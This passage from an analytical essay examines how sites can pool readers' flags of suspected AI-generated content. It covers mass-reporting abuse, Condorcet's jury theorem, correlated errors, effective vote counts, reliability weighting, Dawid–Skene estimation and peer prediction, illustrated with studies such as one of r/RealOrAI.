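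The dispute over AI provides some direct evidence of such behaviour. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities. Twenty-one of these exist to support, oppose or debate AI, and 30.0% of the posts there were toxic, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. Attacks on people who oppose AI made up 67.2% of the toxic posts in communities that support it, while attacks on its supporters made up 46.5% in communities that oppose it. This hostility could motivate members to flag falsely.

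Zhang and colleagues also read all 25 posts that their search had classed as harassment or pressure in pro-AI and anti-AI communities. Of the 12 from pro-AI communities, five proposed a concrete step, such as reporting anti-AI users to Reddit's administrators or coordinating votes. The other seven complained of harassment by the other side. Of the 13 from anti-AI communities, five described a concrete step, such as reporting AI-generated images as spam or reposting AI-generated videos to set off copyright detection.

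Ten posts are very little evidence, although the true number is probably much higher. Zhang and colleagues searched mainly for tool names, and their own check showed that this missed most actions that involved no named tool. People who plan false reports also have good reason to do so in private. But none of the ten posts is an example of a false AI flag. Someone who reports an AI-generated image as spam cites the wrong violation but may be right about where the image came from.

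None of these works documents a group flagging writing it knew to be human in order to get it hidden, or measures how often this happens. There are still two reasons to expect it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) reports that authors have lost book deals and jobs over suspected AI writing, so an accusation can do real damage. People have also repeatedly abused report buttons that work in much the same way.

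### What people have done with other report buttons

Meta uses "mass reporting" to mean coordinated abuse of its reporting systems to get accounts or content wrongly removed, and "brigading" to mean coordinated harassment, such as flooding someone with messages.

The best-documented case comes from Vietnam. Meta (2021) announced in December that it had removed a network of accounts used to coordinate false reports against activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government. The operators submitted hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*. They relied mainly on authentic accounts and duplicates of them, so a rule that counted only real people's reports would have stopped only part of the campaign.

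Some operators also faked evidence. According to a passage of Meta's announcement reproduced by Hack Liberty, they used fake accounts to pose as their targets so that they could report the real accounts as fake. This is the closest parallel to a false AI flag, because the lie was about who was genuine. An attacker could similarly publish chatbot text under a name resembling a writer's and cite it as proof that the writer uses chatbots, though none of these sources records anyone doing so.

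Other campaigns made less effort to hide. Earlier in 2021, Facebook removed a Vietnamese group called "E47", which had mobilised its members to report posts they disliked (Pearson, *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*, Reuters). Mass reporting is not always political. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of why people flag content, cites research on the Chinese network Weibo, where fans openly organised to report criticism of their favourite celebrities. A popular author's fans could likewise organise to flag critical reviews as AI-generated.

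Sybil accounts are available in large numbers. Meta (2026) reported finding about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta thinks the makers were probably storing them as "pre-aged inventory", so that they would look established when used. Nothing links these accounts to false reports, but their existence undermines the defence of accepting flags only from accounts above a certain age.

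These cases show that people are willing and able to abuse reporting systems, but they provide much less evidence of how often this happens or succeeds. Meta's *Security* counts more than 200 takedowns since 2017, a total that also covers espionage and covert influence campaigns and includes only operations Meta caught. Meta describes what the Vietnamese network attempted, which does not establish how many of its targets lost posts or accounts.

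AI flags may be easier to abuse than the reports in these cases. A moderator can dismiss a false nudity complaint by looking at the picture. To check a complaint about AI authorship, the moderator has to judge the text, which most people do little better than chance, or use a detector, which often needs more text than a short comment contains. It is also hard to prove that a flagger lied, because many honest readers suspect human writing of being AI-generated.

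### What a false flag costs and what it pays

If a site hides any post that receives ten flags, ten accounts can hide any post, whatever it contains. The post is hidden even if 5,000 other readers are sure that a person wrote it, because the site counts flags but not the readers who saw nothing wrong.

Attackers often need fewer than ten accounts to hide a post, because some readers have already flagged it by mistake. At the earlier rate of one wrong flag for every 200 readers, a human post with 1,000 readers already has about five flags, so five more are enough. Widely read authors are therefore the easiest to attack under such a rule.

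Review bombing, in which a group floods a product with bad reviews, is harder than mass flagging when the product already has many reviews. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* had an average of 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews, and lowering a plain average from 4.1 to 4.0 would take 154 one-star reviews. A product with the same average from 20 reviews would fall below 4.0 after one. A fixed flag threshold doesn't rise with the number of people who have already judged an item, so it gives widely reviewed items no such protection.

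Whether an attack is worthwhile for one flagger depends on three quantities. A false flag pays when

benefit > chance of being caught × penalty

If a false flag has a benefit of 1 and a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed 20 to make the flag a net loss on average. An account that keeps making false flags will make an average of 20 by the time the site catches it, so the penalty has to outweigh the gains from all 20.

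A 5% chance of being caught is plausible. To catch a false flagger, a site has to review the flag, establish that a person wrote the post, and conclude that the flagger acted in bad faith. If it reviews a quarter of flags, can establish human authorship in 40% of those cases, and recognises bad faith in half of those, the chance is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 5%. Better reviewing reduces the penalty a site needs. At a 25% chance of being caught, a penalty above 4 is enough.

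Penalties of 20 are hard to impose when the worst a site can do is close an account. Someone who has used an account for ten years may value it that highly, but someone with a stockpile of accounts does not. If hiding a post takes ten flags, and each flag carries a 5% chance of losing the account that made it, the owner of the stockpile loses an average of one account for every two posts hidden. The only real deterrent is then the cost of creating or buying replacements.

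Harsh penalties also fall on honest readers, who make mistakes too. Suppose a site penalises every flag it finds to be wrong, and sets the penalty just high enough to cancel out a benefit of 1 from a deliberate false flag. A wrong flag then brings an average penalty of 1, whatever its motive. On the forum in the worked example where AI wrote 10% of posts, 36% of honest readers' flags were wrong, so an honest reader loses an average of 0.36 per flag. Where AI wrote 1% of posts, 86% were wrong, and the average loss is 0.86. A volunteer who gets nothing from flagging except the feeling of having helped would soon stop, while attackers with disposable accounts would carry on.

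A site can limit penalties to patterns that honest mistakes rarely produce, such as one account's wrong flags all targeting the same rival. It can also change how it combines flags, for example by giving less weight to unreliable flaggers or requiring agreement between people who usually disagree.

### Making accusers put up money

The art communities that Shen and colleagues studied have tried to make accusations costly. In many AI duidus, the accuser and the artist each hand money to an intermediary, commonly two or three times the price of the commission, and the winner of the vote receives both stakes. Participants saw this partly as a way to compensate falsely accused artists. It also put pressure on accusers, one of whom told the researchers that an accuser who refuses to bet is "defaming the author".

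Equal stakes protect artists less than they seem to. An accuser expects to lose money only if they think they will lose the bet more than half the time. Someone who expects to win can profit from accusing even with no other motive, so the stake encourages confident accusers as well as deterring careless ones.

Accusers have good reason to be confident. Of the 20 outcomes that the 17 participants reported, accusers had won ten, eight had been cancelled, and two were still in progress. No artist had won. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their sample includes few accused artists and may underrepresent cases that ended in the artist's favor. Some of the accused artists may also have used AI. But the procedure would poorly protect even an innocent artist. Refusing the challenge looks like guilt. In one case the rules changed during the livestream, and another artist learned only after losing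 that finishing the drawing by hand was not enough to win. Some accusers and intermediaries muted viewers who disagreed.

Both sides also used the size of the stake tactically. Artists sometimes proposed a large sum to deter a challenger, which an artist who had used AI could also do. Accusers sometimes lowered the sum to get the artist to agree to take part. One participant who acted as an intermediary thought the money mattered less than the publicity.

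The main weakness is that voters watch the artist draw a new picture and then decide whether AI made the old one. In one case, 157 of 202 voters (78%) decided that it had. A livestream can show that an artist has the skill to make the disputed picture, but not that they made it. If voters wrongly decide that AI made the picture, the false accuser collects the money and the honest artist pays.

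## When pooling many judgements helps and when it makes errors worse

A large vote can be far more accurate than the people who cast it, or less accurate, depending on how often each voter is right and how far voters make the same mistakes. The size of the majority doesn't show which has happened, so the audience's 157 to 45 vote against the accused artist isn't necessarily more reliable than a single accuser's judgement.

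### The jury theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains the French mathematician Condorcet's 1785 theorem about groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. The theorem assumes that every member is more likely to be right than wrong, and that members' errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority is right more often as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If errors are independent but members are more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

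Russell and colleagues' readers provide an example of each case. On the articles by GPT-4o, the experts wrongly flagged 4% of human-written texts and the non-experts 51.7%. A majority of five wrongly flags a text when at least three members do. For five independent experts, the chance is

10 × 0.04³ × 0.96² + 5 × 0.04⁴ × 0.96 + 0.04⁵ ≈ 0.0006

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three and four people out of five, respectively. The result is 0.06%, or about one human-written article in 1,700. The table shows the same calculation for both kinds of reader.

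| Who decides | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 92.7% | 4.0% |
| Majority of 5 experts | 99.7% | 0.06% |
| One non-expert | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| Majority of 5 non-experts | 62% | 53% |
| Majority of 101 non-experts | 91% | 63% |

Pooling nearly eliminates the experts' errors, but it makes false accusations by non-experts more common. With an even larger crowd of non-experts, the rate of false accusations would approach 100%.

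The non-experts did worse than a coin toss on human writing, so pooling their votes harms human authors. Yet they appear to meet Condorcet's condition, because they were right about 52.5% of the time on an even mix of articles. To protect authors, readers have to be better than chance on human-written text alone.

A different cut-off can help such a crowd. If a site acted only when more than 54.2% of readers said "AI", halfway between the rates at which non-experts said this of AI-written and human-written articles, a large enough crowd would get most articles right. Bringing both kinds of error down to 5% would take roughly 1,100 independent readers per article, and the site would have to know the readers' error rates in advance to choose the cut-off.

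Pooling works much better when individuals are moderately accurate. *Warning*, an experiment on recognising computer-generated speech, measured how often listeners would rate a fake clip as more suspicious than a genuine one, where chance would give 50%. Individual listeners scored 73.8%, and the average of everyone's answers scored 95.5%, on a par with the best automated detectors. Hearing examples of fakes beforehand barely helped individuals, and the crowd did just as well without the examples.

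Condorcet's jury theorem applies to majority votes, which require counting votes for both answers, but a flag button records only votes that an article is AI-generated. When three of five expert readers must flag an article, the majority wrongly flags 0.06% of human-written articles. If a site acts on any three flags from 100 such readers, it wrongly acts against 77% of human-written articles.

### What correlated errors do to a vote

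Real readers do not err independently, because some human writing looks suspicious to nearly everyone. Suppose one human article in 50 looks suspicious in this way, and each expert has a 60% chance of flagging it. If the average false-positive rate is still 4%, each expert would flag 2.9% of the other human articles.

| Human articles wrongly flagged | One reader | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
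|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary articles (98%) | 2.9% | 0.02% | Almost none |
| Suspicious-looking articles (2%) | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| All articles | 4.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |

A majority vote of five now makes 23 times as many errors as five independent experts would. Enlarging the crowd to 101 makes the result slightly worse, because a big crowd flags almost all of the misleading articles. Pooling still halves the overall error rate, but while most authors are almost never wrongly flagged, those whose writing looks suspicious go from a 60% risk of being flagged to near certainty. If non-native speakers or formal stylists write most of the misleading articles, the vote will look accurate overall but treat them very unfairly.

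This remains possible even though Russell and colleagues' expert majority misclassified none of 150 human articles, because a majority with a 1.4% error rate would also make no errors on that many articles about one time in eight.

Statisticians summarise the loss with the effective number of votes, the number of independent votes that would be as informative as the correlated ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones. A common version of the formula, which Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, trace to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, is

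effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. When votes are independent, the variance of their average is proportional to 1/n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, so the formula divides n by this factor to get the number of independent votes with the same variance.

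If the correlation between votes is 0.1, 100 votes carry about as much information as 9 independent ones (100 ÷ 10.9), and 1,000 votes carry as much as 9.9. No crowd can exceed 10, because the effective number of votes never rises above 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation. A post with 1,000 accusations may therefore have hardly more evidence against it than a post with 100.

The formula describes how much the average vote varies, so it can underestimate the chance of a wrong majority. In the example with misleading articles, the correlation is about 0.17, so the formula treats five votes as worth three. But three independent experts would wrongly flag 0.5% of human articles by majority vote, while the five correlated experts wrongly flag 1.4%. The effective number is best used as a warning that many votes may be worth only a few.

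*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven companies on whether one sentence followed from another, using 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%.

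Using more models, or models from a greater variety of companies, did not stop them from making similar errors. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more alike when both models were accurate. A moderator who asks several leading chatbots about a post may therefore get far fewer independent opinions than the number of chatbots, though these tests did not involve recognising AI text. People did better on Kohli's items, but ten human annotators were still equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

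### Where the correlation comes from

Voters can make the same mistakes without influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting error to assume that people who vote in secret make independent errors, since shared evidence and ways of thinking also produce correlation. When people flag content as AI-generated, their errors are correlated mainly because they rely on the same cues, see earlier votes and use the same detectors.

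If everyone has heard that em dashes are a sign of AI, they will suspect the same human authors. Morgenstern and colleagues describe a loop on Wikipedia in which editors add features they have noticed to an essay on the signs of AI writing, and later editors cite the essay when they tag pages. Sixty-six of the editors who placed tags had also edited the essay. Editors who cited it drew on a narrower range of wording than those who did not. A shared list may well make each editor more accurate, since experienced people wrote it, but it also makes their remaining mistakes more alike.

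Language models can also share a false cue, and pooling their judgements would then repeat the mistake. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models on students' group-chat messages and on AI messages imitating such a chat. Most of the chat-trained models treated long words, many nouns and adjectives, and difficult prose as signs of AI. In these chats that was backwards, because the AI messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. The paper suggests that the models may have absorbed an outdated stereotype, though its data could not test this explanation.

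When a site shows earlier votes, later readers can follow them. For *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a randomised experiment on a news-discussion site. According to MIT News, they altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, so that any difference in later votes had to come from the rating itself. An artificial positive rating made later positive ratings 32% more likely, and the effect accumulated. Other users tended to correct artificial negative ratings.

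The correction can protect accused authors only if readers can vote the other way. Readers can upvote a comment that was unfairly downvoted, but they have no equivalent way to counter an "AI" flag on a site without a "human" button. The positive effect also applies to accusations. When someone comments "this is AI", each early upvote on that comment makes further ones more likely.

In *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds*, participants estimated the prices of paintings. After group discussions, their estimates were closer together and they were more confident, but their confidence rose by about as much for paintings they had not discussed. Agreement and confidence in a comment thread are therefore weak evidence that its members are right.

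Bertalanič and Fortuna saw a more extreme version of this among copies of a language model. When 30 copies solved hard arithmetic problems separately, their answers were about as varied as those of six independent solvers. When the copies could read one another's answers and revise their own, the figure dropped to 1.8. Human readers are probably less conformist, but a site can easily avoid the risk by hiding the flag count until a reader has decided.

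Pooling votes helps less when readers copy the same AI detector, because their votes become correlated. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) relates the correlation between voters to a model in which some of them follow an outside "opinion leader", a role a detector can play. In the simplest case, the detector is as accurate as the readers, and each reader independently has the same chance of copying it instead of judging the text. The correlation between two readers' votes is then that chance squared. If a third of readers copy the detector, the correlation is 0.11 and 100 votes are worth about eight independent ones. If half do, 100 votes are worth about four.

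Using several detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. In the 2023 test on essays by Chinese students, discussed in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. Seven independent detectors with the same average error rate would all have wrongly flagged at most three.

### A crowd tested on images and video

Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, measured how a real crowd performed, whereas these calculations show what a crowd could do. Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI judge whether images, videos and audio clips are real or AI-generated. Submitters mark an item "help" if they don't know the answer, or "guess" if they know it and are testing the community. Those who mark an item "guess" aren't allowed to post the answer in the thread. After 12 hours, a bot publishes a score from 0 to 1 for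 how strongly the comments lean towards AI and asks the submitter of a "guess" item for the answer.

Elmas collected posts up to April 2026 and analysed those made after the bot arrived in May 2025. Of 898 "guess" posts, 285 had both a crowd score and an answer from the submitter. If a score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of AI, the crowd was right on 72.3% of those 285 posts. Someone who always answered "real" would have been right on 58%.

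| Kind of item | Posts | AI items caught | Real items called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 179 | 58 of 74 (78%) | 34 of 105 (32%) |
| Video | 44 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Digital art | 38 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| Type not given | 24 | 8 of 9 (89%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| All | 285 | 95 of 119 (80%) | 55 of 166 (33%) |

The crowd missed 24 AI items and wrongly labelled 55 real items as AI, so most of its errors affected people who had made or photographed something themselves. Digital art had the lowest false-positive rate, but with only 23 real items, the difference could be due to chance.

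Of the items that the crowd called AI, 63% really were, but 42% of the tested items were AI-generated. With a base rate of 10%, Bayes' rule gives

0.80 × 0.10 ÷ (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.33 × 0.90) ≈ 0.21

Only about 21% of the crowd's AI verdicts would be right, and the rest would falsely accuse human authors. If 30% of items were AI-generated, half of the verdicts would be right, and at 1%, about one in 40 would be. A site could require a score well above 0.5 before acting, which would reduce false accusations but let more AI items through.

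The 21% figure holds only if the crowd has the same error rates elsewhere, which is doubtful. Submitters chose the items, presumably because they expected them to be hard, so the crowd might do better on an ordinary feed. Only 37% of "guess" posts had a verified answer, and the submitters who replied may differ from those who did not. The bot also relies on submitters to answer honestly. Members come to r/RealOrAI to look for AI, which probably makes them quicker to suspect it than people scrolling through a feed. All the items were images, video or audio, so the error rates don't carry over to text.

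#### Growing suspicion

Over the year, the crowd became more likely to call real items AI, with the odds of this mistake rising by about 16% a month (p = 0.007). The crowd also seemed to catch more of the AI items, though the evidence for that trend was slightly weaker (p = 0.056). The two changes roughly cancelled out. The paper's introduction says that accuracy declined, but in its analysis, the overall change was not significant (p = 0.22).

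Members thus seem to have become more willing to say "AI" without getting better or worse at telling AI content from real content. Overall accuracy held steady, but more of the errors now fall on honest authors. The items with no type in the table suggest the same shift. The community stopped labelling media types in March 2026, so most of these posts are probably recent, and the crowd called more than half of the real ones AI. Elmas can't say whether the cause is better generators, a change in the community's habits or a change in what people submit.

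#### When commenters give reasons

The community requires anyone who calls an item AI to explain why. Elmas used language models to classify comments that gave an explicit reason, such as "AI because the hands are wrong". On "guess" posts with known answers, 66% of the individual verdicts in these comments were right. Elmas then took the majority verdict on each post.

| Reasoned comments on the post | Posts | Majority right |
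|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 65% |
| 2, in agreement | 26 | 65% |
| 3 | 20 | 45% |
| 4 or more | 27 | 85% |

Elmas concludes that pooling helps once enough people give reasons. On posts with four or more comments, the majority was right 85% of the time. This is encouraging, but it rests on only 27 verdicts, 23 of them correct, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%. The drop at three comments is another reason for doubt. If three commenters were each right 66% of the time and judged independently, their majority would be right 73% of the time, but the majority on these posts was right only 45% of the time. In nine of its 11 mistakes, it called a real item AI, which fits a shared tendency to suspect AI. Across all posts with three or more comments, the majority was right on 32 of 47, or 68%, hardly better than a single comment.

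Posts that attract four reasoned comments may also contain clearer evidence. Even on these posts, the reported figures imply that the majority called 3 of 13 real items AI. If 10% of items were AI-generated, about 31% of the majority's AI verdicts would be right.

Elmas also compares the crowd's 72.3% accuracy with the 62% average for people judging images alone in an online game, and suggests that discussion helps. But individual commenters on r/RealOrAI scored 66%, so much of the gap could come from pooling many opinions, with or without discussion. Commenters could read earlier comments, but Elmas did not measure how much these influenced them.

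#### Checking the source

Of the 10,745 reasoned comments, 70.5% mentioned something visible or audible, such as odd hands or blurred text. Only 3.9% reported checking where the item came from, for example with a reverse image search. This is partly because the rules forbid revealing answers, which a link to the original photograph would do. Pointing out odd hands is also much less work than tracing a source.

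From February 2026, the bot added a short summary of the community's arguments to its score. These summaries seem to favour source checks, which appeared in 20.6% of the 821 summaries but only 3.9% of individual comments. Some increase is expected because a summary covers several comments. With six comments per summary, at least one would include a source check 21% of the time. But the same calculation would put arguments about whether a scene is plausible in 75% of summaries, and they appeared in only 22.7%, close to their 20.7% share of individual comments.

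Elmas takes this as evidence that a community filters out poor arguments, because one definite finding can settle a discussion when many vague impressions cannot. This is plausible, but a language model appears to write the summaries, so the preference may come from the model. The two sets of material also differ, since 774 of the 821 summaries concern "help" posts, where people are free to post the source.

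Source checks mostly helped real items. Only 31.7% of the comments that cited one concluded that the item was AI, compared with 53.1% of all reasoned comments. Commenters who claimed personal expertise, such as nurses assessing a hospital scene, also leaned towards "real". A vote counts each of these people the same as someone who thought the picture looked odd, although a single link to an original from 2019 could be stronger evidence than all the other comments. Elmas warns that a convincing but false source check could sway a thread as easily as a correct one.

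## Weighting flaggers and requiring agreement across groups

A simple vote counts every reader equally, although some readers are right far more often than others and some vote as a bloc. A site that records who flagged what can do better by giving more weight to people who are usually right, or by acting only when people who usually disagree reach the same verdict. Most of the evidence for either approach comes from other tasks, such as labelling data and rating fact-checks, and very little from flags on AI-written text.

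### What one flag is worth

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, each flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-made. Adding logarithms gives the same result, so a site can keep a running total in which each flag counts

ln(true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

and each reader who judged the text and did not flag it counts

ln((1 − true-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate))

The table applies this to the error rates that Russell and colleagues measured on articles by GPT-4o.

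| Reader | Weight of a flag | Weight of not flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | +3.14 | −2.58 |
| Non-expert | +0.09 | −0.11 |

One expert flag counts as much as about 34 non-expert flags. If AI writes 10% of posts, the log-odds that a post is AI-written start at ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9), or −2.20. One expert flag raises them to 0.95, a probability of 72%, and a second independent one raises them to 4.09, or 98%. On the other four batches, which are a fairer test of the experts, each expert flag added 2.6 instead of about 3.14.

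Counting the readers who don't flag an article matters most when readers are bad at detecting AI text. Suppose 100 non-experts judge an article and 52 flag it. The flags alone add 4.80 to the log-odds, which would raise the probability that the article is AI-generated from 10% to 93%. But the 48 readers who did not flag it subtract 5.25, and the correct probability is about 7%, because non-experts flag about half of all human articles. A site with only an "AI" button can't make this correction unless it knows who read the article and decided against flagging it.

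Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that log-odds weights give the best possible decision. The proof assumes that judges make independent errors and that each judge's exact reliability is known, but neither is true of real flaggers.

Adding flaggers' weights overstates the evidence when their errors are correlated. In the earlier example, one human article in 50 looked suspicious to nearly everyone, and each expert had a 60% chance of flagging it. After three expert flags, the probability of AI authorship would be 95%, but the sum of the weights gives 99.9%. A moderator who relied on the sum would expect about one wrong accusation in 1,400 such cases, when the actual rate would be one in 21.

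A flagger's reliability also changes between batches of text. Expert 2 in Russell and colleagues' experiment made no false flags in the GPT-4o batch. A false-positive rate of zero gives an infinite weight, so a single flag from this reader would decide any case. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each count, which gives a weight of 3.4. The same reader did much worse on the Claude batch, where the weight falls to 0.9. A site that kept using the old weight would treat the reader's flags on that batch as 12 times stronger evidence than they were.

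Weighting protects authors against crowds of new accounts. If a site treats unknown accounts as non-experts, ten flags from them raise the estimated probability that a post is AI-generated from 10% to only 22%, whereas a rule that hides any post after ten flags would hide that post. A few dozen accounts could still overcome this protection, so a starting weight of zero is safer for unknown accounts.

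### Finding out who is reliable

The most direct way to measure each flagger's accuracy is to mix items of known origin into what they review and count how often they classify those items correctly. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, call these gold sets. The human items can come from writing that predates ChatGPT, and a model can write the AI ones.

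Measuring a low false-positive rate this way takes many test items. If a reader wrongly flags four of 100 human test items, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 10%, and the weight of that reader's flag from about 2.2 to 4.4. If one in every 50 posts is a human test item, the reader would have to read 5,000 posts to give even this rough an estimate. Readers may also recognize old posts as test items because they mention old events.

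Steinhardt and colleagues object that gold sets make no sense for tasks with many equally good answers. The objection applies if a flag means "slop", which has no correct answer to test against, but not if it means that AI produced the wording. They also warn that people who collude can defeat the method.

A site can learn the same thing from posts that moderators review anyway. Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*, designed a program called Detective that does this for fake news. It gives each user two accuracies, the chance of flagging a fake story and the chance of leaving a true one alone, and allows for users who never look. In each round, Detective

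1. calculates from flags and non-flags how likely each story is to be fake;
2. multiplies that probability by the number of people who would still see the story;
3. sends the few highest-scoring stories to an expert, and the site blocks those that the expert calls fake;
4. updates the record of everyone who saw the reviewed stories.

Using the best current estimate of each user's accuracy in the first step is a mistake. Tschiatschek and colleagues give an example with two users. One is known to be barely better than chance, and the other is either always right or always wrong, but the program doesn't know which. A program that relies on its best estimates keeps following the first user and never learns whether the second is reliable. Detective instead draws each user's accuracy at random from the values that fit their record, so users with short records sometimes influence what the expert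 reviews.

In simulations on a network of 4,039 Facebook users, Detective did almost as well as a program that already knew which stories were fake, and it still worked when most users were hostile. But the simulated hostile users were wrong 90% of the time about everything, whereas a real attacker would flag honestly most of the time. A flag from one of the simulated hostile users has a weight of ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9), or −2.2, so it is evidence that the story is true.

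Detective also assumes that its expert is always right. For AI text, that expert may be a moderator using a detector, and the weights would then measure agreement with the detector. Readers who copied their verdicts from the same software would get the highest weights.

It is also unclear how many people are good at spotting AI text. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite a LinkedIn study in which only a small number of users were consistently good at spotting fake accounts. If the same holds for AI text, a site would give most flaggers a weight near zero and depend on a few.

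#### Trust that an attacker can spend

Someone can earn a high weight honestly and then use it for one dishonest flag. With the same correction as before, an account that catches 95% of AI posts and has wrongly flagged none of 100 human posts has a weight of 4.6. One false flag against a rival raises the estimated probability that the rival's post is AI-generated from 10% to 92%. If moderators discover the lie, the weight falls only to 3.9, and the next false flag still raises the probability from 10% to 84%.

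A cap on weights limits the damage. If no flag can count for more than 2, one account can raise the probability to at most 45%, and two accounts can raise it to 86%. The cap also reduces the influence of real experts. A site can also choose at random which trusted readers judge a post, so that an attacker with a good record rarely gets to judge the intended victim's posts.

### When nobody knows the answers

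In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates everyone's reliability without any known answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a workhorse of crowdsourcing, the practice of collecting many people's answers to the same questions. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes the procedure, which for AI flags would go like this:

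1. Guess the origin of each post, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each reader's true-positive and false-positive rates.
3. Use those rates to weight the readers and recalculate the probability that each post is AI-made.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Weighting flaggers by their estimated accuracy can work very well. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a crowd made up mostly of spammers, in which majority voting fails but the Dawid–Skene method quickly finds the right answers. Agreement reveals who is accurate because accurate people agree with one another more often than chance would produce, while careless people don't.

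The method fails when inaccurate readers agree. It assumes that readers' mistakes are independent given the true answer, but readers who share a false rule make the same mistakes. Suppose two perfect experts and three readers who flag anything formal judge the same 20 posts.

| Posts | Three rule-followers | Two experts | Majority says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 formal, AI-made | Flag | Flag | AI |
| 5 plain, AI-made | Don't flag | Flag | Human |
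| 5 formal, human-made | Flag | Don't flag | AI |
| 5 plain, human-made | Don't flag | Don't flag | Human |

The majority labels formal posts as AI and plain posts as human. The rule-followers always agree with these labels, so they appear never to be wrong. The experts flag half of the posts labeled AI and half of those labeled human, so they get zero weight. Recalculating with these weights gives the same verdicts, and the procedure stops. It has wrongly accused every human author who writes formally and classed the only two competent readers as guessers. With hidden test items, the site would have found that the experts were competent and the rule-followers were guessing.

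*Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) reports that the procedure does better from a carefully calculated starting point than from a random one. But no starting point calculated from the readers' answers alone can show that a widely shared rule is false. On r/RealOrAI, Elmas found more than twice as many real items called AI as AI items missed, so the method would probably give the most weight to the most suspicious members.

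#### A dishonest majority

Steinhardt and colleagues proved that a site can cope even when most raters are dishonest and working together, provided that it checks a few items itself. The checks are necessary because, if fewer than half of the raters are honest, the others can copy the honest raters' pattern of answers and apply it to the wrong items. Both groups then look equally consistent, and the site needs its own checks to tell them apart.

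The method looks for groups of raters who agree. If at least a fifth of raters are reliable, they form a cluster of at least that size, and at most five separate clusters that large can exist. The site judges a few randomly chosen items itself and keeps the cluster that best matches its verdicts. Any two raters will have judged few of the same items, so the method has to infer clusters from the whole pattern of ratings. It also limits how many items each rater can endorse, so someone who flags half the site can't outweigh an honest reader who flags a tenth.

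A rater who agrees with the site's own verdict three times out of five can count as reliable, and the number of checks does not grow with the size of the crowd. But the proof requires a very large number of ratings from each person, growing with 1 ÷ (β × α³ × ε⁴), where β is the share of items to pick out, α the share of reliable raters and ε the tolerated error. With β at 10%, α at 20% and ε at 10%, this is 12.5 million ratings per person before allowing for a constant factor. Steinhardt and colleagues say this figure is probably higher than necessary, and a site might need far fewer in practice.

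The proof also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and judge randomly assigned items. But people choose which posts to flag, and sincere readers often make the same mistake. In the example with 20 posts, however, two of the five readers are reliable, and checking a few random posts would identify them.

#### Paying for honest reports

Peer prediction scores a person's report by comparing it with other people's reports, again without known answers. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) traces the idea to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, who showed that such a score can make honest reporting the best strategy.

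Suppose a randomly chosen reader flags a post 70% of the time when another reader suspects AI, and 20% of the time when that other reader doesn't. The site treats a flag as a prediction that the other reader has a 70% chance of flagging the post, and a "human" verdict as a prediction of 20%. It then scores each reader by the natural logarithm of the probability their prediction gave to what the other reader actually did. Someone who suspects AI expects a score of −0.61 from flagging and −1.19 from saying "human", so answering honestly gives them the higher expected score.

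The score rewards readers for reporting their honest impressions, which may be wrong. If most readers believe that em dashes prove AI authorship, a reader who reports that impression will match the others and score well. Readers can also score higher by colluding than by reporting honestly. If they all agree to flag everything, each scores ln(0.7), or −0.36, on every post.

#### The surprisingly popular answer

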